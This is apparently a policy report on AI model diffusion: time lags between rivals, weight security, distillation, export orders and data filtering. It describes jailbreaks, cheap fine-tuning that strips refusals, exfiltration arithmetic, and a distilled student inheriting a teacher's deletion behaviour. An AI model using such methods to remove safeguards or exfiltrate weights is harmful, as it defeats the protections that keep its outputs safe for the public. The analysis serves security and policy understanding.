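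A few cases show how long competitors took to match an advance whose method the developer had not published.

| Advance | First shown | Matched by | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's general ability | March 2023 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 12 months |
| OpenAI's Sora, which makes realistic videos up to a minute long | February 2024 | Kuaishou's Kling, June 2024 | 4 months |
| OpenAI's reasoning model o1 | September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

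DeepSeek published its training method along with R1's weights, so every laboratory could use it. A senior OpenAI researcher said publicly that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

The estimate of four to twelve months is rough and could be too low or too high. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so counting from then would add seven months to the first case. But competitors may have known how to match an advance well before they had the chips to do it. Sastry and colleagues note that the first groups to reproduce GPT-3, whose design OpenAI had published, already had a lot of computing power or had received large grants. The estimate also comes from famous cases, and smaller tricks that never appear in a product announcement may stay secret for longer because competitors don't know to look for them.

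Recent estimates put open-weight models about four to eight months behind closed ones on average, which suggests a similar figure. That lag reflects differences in money, chips and data as well as secret methods, so secrecy alone probably accounts for only part of it.

### When AI does the research

Unlike a human researcher, an AI system that could do the same job would be a file, and its owner could run as many copies as the available chips allowed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the number of AI researchers is

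copies = A × K / c

where K is the computing power set aside for running them, A is the efficiency of the methods and c is the computing power that one copy needs. If one chip could run ten such researchers, 760 chips, the threshold in November's American export rule, could run 7,600. A method that doubled efficiency would make it 15,200.

AI research labour would still be rival, because each copy of a model uses chip time. But the number of chips would limit it, not the number of researchers, so visa rules and travel bans would restrict little. Tacit knowledge would also lose the protection it has when it exists only in a person's head. A model's tacit knowledge is in its weights, so anyone who copies the weights gets it too, even if nobody can explain it.

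Evidence from 2026 shows AI doing much of this work but still depending on people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts. According to Decrypt's account of the report, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

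That percentage doesn't measure how much human time the changes took. A person who spends a minute approving a plan and one who spends a day rewriting the code both count as contributing. If people once spent ten hours on each change and now spend one, the same staff could make ten times as many changes even if every change still needed a human.

In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI agents there now control part of the computing budget and choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has not disclosed how large that part is, and that Kavukcuoglu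 thinks full self-improvement is still far away.

Other projects have needed very few people. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. One person was enough because a computer could easily check every step. A new way of training models is harder to check, since the only sure test may be to train a large model with it.

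### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

If research needs experiments, and experiments need chips, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by designing better experiments. If σ is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however many researchers are added.

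Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight in the standard formula that Whitfill and Wu use, and a laboratory gets 100 times as much labour but no more computing power for experiments.

| σ | Increase in effective research |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | Just under twofold |
| Near 0 | None |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw computing power, they got 2.58. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if it could replace labour.

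But the largest models also grew, so a full-scale experiment became more expensive even as each operation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could afford, they estimated σ at about zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu don't say which result to believe, and their 27 yearly observations are too few to settle it. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments, and they admit it could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong.

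*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways around a shortage of computing power. Researchers could learn to predict the results of large runs from small ones, design experiments that use less computing power, or look for improvements that need no experiments. But it also warns that past progress may have depended on growing computing power, and that some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available.

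Human labour could be the bottleneck instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency lets each chip do more research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If people must still do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. More copies of the same AI would not raise that limit, but an AI that had learned the missing skills would.

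In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated whether AI already contributes enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. This requires a 1% improvement in methods to speed up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1%. They calculate that each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make research 2.4 times as productive, while the required 15% would make it four times as productive.

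They found signs that the gain per point was rising. They based the 9% on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may not measure research productivity well. Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check on their earlier work.

The value of σ determines which controls on chips would slow research. If it is well below 1, limiting the computing power available for experiments would slow even a laboratory with unlimited AI staff. If it is well above 1, a small group with a copied model and a few thousand chips could make rapid progress on new methods. In both cases, a thief who took the weights of a capable enough model would also get a research staff without having to recruit any experts.

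## Keeping model weights secret

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and send customers only the models' outputs. Of the copyable inputs to AI, weights are probably the easiest to keep secret. Researchers can pass on a method in conversation, and much training data comes from public sources, but a company can keep its weights in a few guarded places.

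### What a company can do while it holds every copy

Every request to a hosted model passes through the company's machines. The company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs that check the questions and answers. It can also keep records, ask customers who they are, ban them, or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes how the company combined these measures for its model Fable 5. Anthropic expected people to find some *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. A narrow jailbreak works for a few such requests, while a universal one works for a wide range of them. Anthropic tried to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, and monitored use so that it could quickly shut down any that succeeded. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days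 to investigate attacks, although some customers disliked this.

A published jailbreak may work for every customer of a hosted model until the company fixes the flaw. On a copied model, the same jailbreak keeps working for as long as the holder likes. The company's filters and records don't come with the weights, and there is no account to ban. The copy does keep the model's trained refusals, but the holder can try to remove them with further training.

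Bans work only if new accounts are hard to get. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the competitors' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the reseller opened another. Stricter identity checks would make accounts harder to get but would also burden honest customers.

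### How copies get out

The simplest way for weights to stop being secret is for the developer to publish them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. Publishing also limits what other companies gain from keeping their own weights secret. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind closed ones, secrecy protects only the abilities that open models have not yet matched.

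People who receive the weights legitimately may also leak them. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French AI company, leaked one of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive said the copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a leak.

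Outsiders may steal the weights too. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 methods of attack, including bribery, hacking and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Hackers once got into the password manager LastPass through media software on an employee's home computer, using a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

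According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights can run it with only chips and a description of its structure, which the weights may reveal. But the thief does not get the developer's chips. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. A thief with one server could run only a tiny fraction of that number.

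### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five levels of protection, each based on the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts | Guarded data centres, monitoring of every copy |
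| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, two layers reduce the chance of theft to one in 100, and four reduce it to one in 10,000. But a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure computer could let an attacker bypass every layer.

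RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company limits access to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

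Laboratories seldom say which level they have reached. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. SL3 has roughly the same aim, although Anthropic did not claim to protect against the most sophisticated insiders. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories had just finished SL2 and were moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If that is right, criminals would find it difficult to steal the weights, but a determined state could probably do it.

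A laboratory might not know that a state had stolen its weights. RAND notes that most such operations go on for years before anyone discovers them. A spy agency would also have little reason to publish its copy.

### Using the size of the file

RAND estimated that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, and a company can use this size to slow a theft. The time needed to send a file is

time = size of the file / rate at which data can leave

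Outgoing bandwidth is rival, because capacity a thief uses to send weights can't carry customers' answers at the same time. Sending a terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits a second. At the slower speed, security staff who notice the extra traffic after two days can cut it off before most of the file has left. Anthropic's controls of May 2025 included early limits on outgoing bandwidth.

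Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought these limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Some arithmetic suggests why both views are plausible. Text takes up about four bytes per token, so a server that produces 40,000 tokens a second sends only about 160 kilobytes a second. A server limited to that rate would need 72 days to send one terabyte. But a company with 1,000 such servers sends a terabyte of answers in less than two hours. A thief who controlled all the servers and hid the weights in 1% of their traffic would need about a week to steal a terabyte.

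The thief can also shrink the file to a quarter of its size by rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4. Someone with physical access could bypass the network and carry a terabyte out on a pocket-sized drive. Once the first copy is out, the developer's bandwidth limits don't affect how quickly it spreads.

Bandwidth limits do even less to protect methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), by RAND researchers, extends the five levels to the techniques behind AI progress. These techniques exist in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give one away in a casual conversation or a conference talk. The main defence is to let each person know only part of the secret, which makes it harder for researchers to work together. A thief who gets the weights may also learn some of the methods used to produce them.

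### What distillation transfers

A customer can copy some of a model's abilities without getting any of its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher), keeps the useful answers and trains another model (the student) on them. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 paper in which researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model, then further trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

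The student model's developer can reuse the teacher model's answers indefinitely, and a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was the attraction for companies short of chips. Buying answers from an American company lets a Chinese company use chips that export controls keep out of China.

Step-by-step solutions usually teach a student model more than final answers do. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on material from three commercial models and tested it on two sets of math problems.

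| Training material | School word problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1% |
| Questions and final answers | 3% | 11% |
| The teacher's worked solutions | 52–55% | 12–16% |

The student probably learned less than its improvement on the easier problems suggests. Meta's fine-tuned version of the same small model scores nearly 78% on those problems, so the worked solutions may mostly have taught the student to use knowledge it already had. On the harder problems, training on worked solutions helped only slightly more than training on final answers.

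The student's size also limits what it can learn. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured how often students could finish a correct line of reasoning after seeing its beginning. The success rate was 71% for a model with 0.6 billion weights and 92% for one with 4 billion. A laboratory that wants to match a leading model therefore still has to train a large model, which takes a lot of chips.

Distillation, in its original technical sense, means training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next word. Companies don't normally reveal all of these probabilities to customers of a hosted model. Many also hide the model's reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer.

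A student can also pick up its teacher's harmful behaviors. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that students trained by a teacher that tended to delete things also deleted things 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the baseline. But the student doesn't get the filters and monitoring on the teacher's servers, and Anthropic thinks the student is also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards against misuse.

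Limits on outgoing bandwidth can't prevent distillation, because distillation uses the model's ordinary answers. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated that the campaigns Anthropic had reported came to 150–400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange. At four bytes a token, that is 0.6–1.6 terabytes of text, about as much data as a leading model's weights.

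### How much of China's progress distillation explains

On 8 September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and calls distillation the "critical core" of how they develop AI. The agencies say the companies used resellers to evade bans on customers in China, and switched to another supplier when one blocked them.

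The agencies advised American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly make their answers to suspected distillers less useful for training. If a company wrongly suspected an honest customer, that customer would get worse answers and might never find out why.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-owned *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) add that the advisory gave no evidence. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

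Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 and V3 were out by January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but mid-2025 would still be too early. The advisory also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert thinks Fable 5 arrived too late to have had much effect on K3.

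These problems don't show that the campaigns never happened. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot, and that it caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. None of the three had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

It is harder to say how much the answers helped. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The amount of distillation also varied widely.

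| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

Lambert thinks DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much, but that the other two companies' data could have meaningfully improved their models. For comparison, Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens at the stage of training where such data is most useful. The figures for the three companies cover only the use of Claude that Anthropic detected.

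The best argument against distillation as the main cause is one Beren (2026) makes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, that most large gains in ability come from *reinforcement learning*. In this stage, developers train a model to reason by having it attempt many problems. A program checks the results, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely, so the model learns from its own attempts and not from another model's answers. A teacher's answers mainly provide an easier start. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason without them, though less efficiently. Beren adds that Chinese companies could also pay experts to write solutions, as American companies do. His company, Zyphra, uses distillation, so he has an interest in defending it.

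A newer technique weakens this argument. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model queried a stronger model for advice during long tasks, then learned from its own attempts. It averaged 59.8 without the adviser, compared with 55.4 when it learned by imitating the advised answers and 52.1 when it learned only from its own unaided successes. A hosted teacher model can therefore contribute at a stage where Beren and Lambert expected it to matter little. But querying the best models so often would be expensive, and nobody has shown that the six companies trained their models this way.

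Distillation has probably helped some Chinese companies catch up faster, especially in skills where American models were far ahead, but the public evidence does not show that it was the main cause. Anthropic thinks distillation matters a great deal and sees it as a further reason for export controls on chips, because large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. Lambert thinks distillation is almost impossible to prevent completely, and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect.

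### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

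The government was reportedly concerned about a jailbreak that unlocked Fable 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, including American organisations that run critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

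Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds it unusual that the order apparently treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and that it treated remote use as an export, contrary to the department's earlier guidance. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department has often sent private letters requiring licences for chip exports, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

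The order could work within hours because the models ran on Anthropic's servers. It would have had a very different effect if the company had already published the weights.

| | Model stays on the company's servers | Company publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Order before release | Keeps the model from customers | Prevents publication |
| Order after release | Stops further use, but customers keep the answers they saved | Can stop new versions, but existing copies keep working |

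A government can wait for evidence of danger before restricting a hosted model, but it has to decide about an open-weight model before publication, when it knows least about how people will use it. An American order also can't prevent a Chinese company from publishing its weights. If a thief has already copied a hosted model, withdrawing it affects only the lawful customers.

The order could be reversed, which made the government's mistakes less harmful but may also have made the order easier to issue. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, although Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users. Some of the people who lost access had used it to find and fix security flaws.

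### Staged release and who gains the time

A company can also release a model in stages, starting with people who will use it for defence. On the day Mythos 5 returned to selected organisations, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In August the Trump administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress considers the framework voluntary in name only, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

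The time that secrecy gives defenders depends on when somebody else releases the weights of an equally capable model. Suppose that happens six months after the company finishes its own.

| Release plan | Time defenders have before unrestricted copies appear | When attackers can try the hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 6 months | Immediately |
| Defenders first, everyone else after 2 months | 6 months | After 2 months |
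| Nobody for 2 months, then everyone | 4 months | After 2 months |

Holding the model back from everyone for two months uses up part of the company's lead and gives defenders nothing, unless the company spends that time improving its safeguards. Giving the model to defenders first lets them use it for the whole six months. Attackers can't use it for the first two months, even through a jailbreak.

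Staged release might also delay the competing model if its developer relies on distillation. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A developer that dependent on new American models might fall behind by up to the full two months, while one that relies on its own data and reinforcement learning would lose little time. The newsletter Interconnect predicts that ending distillation altogether would temporarily set back some Chinese laboratories, especially independent ones, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

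These are forecasts, and there is little direct evidence beyond the case of GPT-2, which outsiders matched six months after OpenAI held it back. Today's leading models cost far more to train, but many more companies can afford to compete. The usual lag of open-weight models also suggests a delay of months rather than years.

Six months helps only defenders who get access and have the staff to use it. In June the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American, so a hospital in Canada would have had to wait, even if it ran the same software as one in Ohio. Giving more defenders access would protect more computers, but it would also raise the chance that an attacker was among them. If partners use the model on the company's servers, the company can cut off anyone who abuses it, but each partner that receives the weights is another possible source of a leak, as Mistral's early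 customer was.

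## Safeguards inside open-weight models, and the data needed to undo them

The only safeguards that go with a published model are those built into its weights. *Tamper resistance* is how hard it is for someone with the weights to remove such a safeguard. Once one person removes it, they can share the altered model with everyone else, as with DRM on games.

### Refusals, unlearning and filtering

Most developers train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place. A developer can also try to remove the knowledge after training, which is called *unlearning*. One such method, *circuit breaking*, uses extra training to scramble the model's internal processing of text on a dangerous subject while preserving its processing of other text. In *data filtering*, the developer removes the dangerous material from the training data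 before training starts, so the model never learns it.

A little fine-tuning undoes refusals and unlearning. Gomes cites a study in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise a model's refusals. Unlearning has done little better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. This is probably because training a finished model mostly suppresses abilities it already has, so a little more training brings them back.

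### A model that never read the material

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, tested whether filtering training data lasts longer. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained two or more terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8–9% of the total. A gentler version used a second program to recheck some flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

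The researchers tested the models with questions on fairly harmless subjects related to bioweapons. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one, but no worse on general knowledge and common sense.

To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not bring back the filtered knowledge. Many honest users fine-tune models for their own work, so they can unintentionally remove a safeguard that fails under ordinary fine-tuning.

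Even without fine-tuning, the filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when one came with the question. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find such a passage could also read it without a model. The ability to use supplied passages can be useful in a hosted model, because the company could keep sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users.

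Filtering training data also seems to work for removing knowledge but not for preventing harmful behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to provoke into toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be abusive or comply with a harmful request without knowing any rare facts.

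The models were small and could not hold a conversation. Multiple-choice questions are also a weak measure of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### What the attack costs

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much. An attacker who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the chips, code and skill to run thousands more.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien's team needed about 17 hours on two H200 chips for four fine-tuning runs, so one full run takes roughly 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. The real cost may be higher, because Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost knowledge, while O'Brien and colleagues say their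 models resisted that much. But even ten times as much fine-tuning would cost only about $500.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them also from AISI, ran an experiment on protein language models. These models are trained on the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as a chatbot is trained on text, and biologists use them to design drugs. Developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without virus proteins in the training data.

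Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. One test was to predict how mutations change a protein. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. A developer who filters therefore gives up very little performance outside virology.

The team then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table gives the cost of restoring a model's basic performance on viral sequences, calculated from the paper's compute figures and its price of $4 per H100-hour.

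| Weights in the model | Cost of chip time to undo the filter |
|---|---|
| 150 million | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 |

The cost of undoing the filter rose roughly in proportion to size between the two largest models. If that trend continued, it would be about $8,000 for a model with 300 billion weights. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but $8,000 would stop only casual attackers.

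They trained each model only once, and more than three-quarters of the largest model's loss on viral sequences came from one family, the retroviruses. They also measured skill with viral proteins, but nobody has worked out how such a score relates to the risk of an attack.

### Whether larger models are harder to restore

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They removed only the medical words and phrases from the training data, rather than whole documents, so the models could still learn from the rest of each document.

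The largest model trained with words and phrases filtered out was only as good with medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Discarding whole documents instead reduced the equivalent computing power by a factor of only about 30. Filtering words and phrases was also harder to undo than unlearning, which an attacker could reverse with about one-thirteenth as many tokens.

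Both 2026 papers find that filtering removes more ability from larger models. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover that ability, while Maiwald and colleagues found that these models needed a larger share.

Much of this disagreement may come from how the two teams chose the amount of training. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to model size, so their largest model had about 30 times as much as their smallest. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. Suppose undoing the filter takes ten times as many tokens in the largest model as in the smallest. As a share of the original training text, the amount needed would then fall to one-third in Rathi and Radford's experiment and rise tenfold in Maiwald and colleagues'. The teams also studied different kinds of model, so their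 results might differ even with the same training plan.

An attacker's cost depends on the total amount of retraining, regardless of what fraction of the original training it represents. That total was small in Maiwald's experiment, where every model recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of its original training data.

### When the missing data is the barrier

If chip time costs $50, a filtered model's protection comes from the attacker's lack of data. O'Brien and colleagues think this could be a serious obstacle. They fine-tuned on an existing collection of about 24,000 documents, part of a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. A collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble, because choosing what belongs in it would take more expertise.

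But the makers paid that $200,000 only once. Building the collection used experts' hours, which are rival, but the finished collection can be copied. The cost therefore protects a filtered model only until somebody shares a suitable collection.

The data for some subjects is already public. Biologists have long published the genetic sequences of the organisms they study, and the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) mentions an American archive with more than 50 petabytes of raw sequences. Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding data from their estimates because most of the data an attacker would need for a protein model is in the public domain.

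The developers of Evo 2, an open model that can design genomes, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. They wanted to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons", as quoted by Euronews (2026). But those sequences stayed public, and other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on ones from viruses that infect humans. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model became better at predicting such viruses.

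Other data does not exist until a laboratory produces it. A genetic sequence alone doesn't show how easily a virus spreads or how ill it makes people. Scientists have to learn that from experiments, which take equipment, materials and trained staff. High-quality data of this kind is still lacking, according to a National Academies report described in Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026).

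| | Already public | Still to be produced |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Genetic sequences of known viruses | Measurements linking sequences to traits |
| Cost to an attacker | Finding and sorting it | Running a laboratory, or obtaining someone else's results |
| Can a government still withhold it? | No | Yes, until the first release |

Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, expects most of the data for future biological models to be of the second kind. Yassif argues that trying to remove data that is already public would probably fail, and would harm the public health systems that use it.

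Withholding data works only if a model can't get the same ability from other data, and the evidence is mixed. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of virus, their models did worse mainly on those families and learned little about them from the remaining families. But further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which no filter had removed, brought the largest filtered model 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's original score for viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

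### Proposals to control biological data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for new data about pathogens. Nearly all biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with a record of who uses it |
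| 2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Certain traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a *trusted research environment*. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and receive only results that pass a check. For the most hazardous data, the weights of any model trained there would also have to stay on that computer. Health researchers already use such systems for patients' records, though not for training large AI models.

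This applies hosted access to data and reduces the number of copies that could leak. If 50 laboratories each hold a copy and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it each year, the data has a 22% chance of staying secret for three years. A single secure site has an 86% chance, even with a yearly risk of 5%. As with a secret method, however, another laboratory may independently get the same results and publish them.

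Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would cover companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. The deadline addresses a real problem, because committees that control access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to answer a request.

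More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it". In August 2026 RAND also recommended tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, was more worried about universities and research institutes than about drug companies, which already keep much of their data private, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

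### Objections to data controls

In a report published before these proposals, the National Academies doubted that anyone could identify the risky data in advance, because it is hard to tell which parts of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. They concluded that regulators would have to restrict large amounts of data, which would hold back research, and recommended making more high-quality biological data publicly available.

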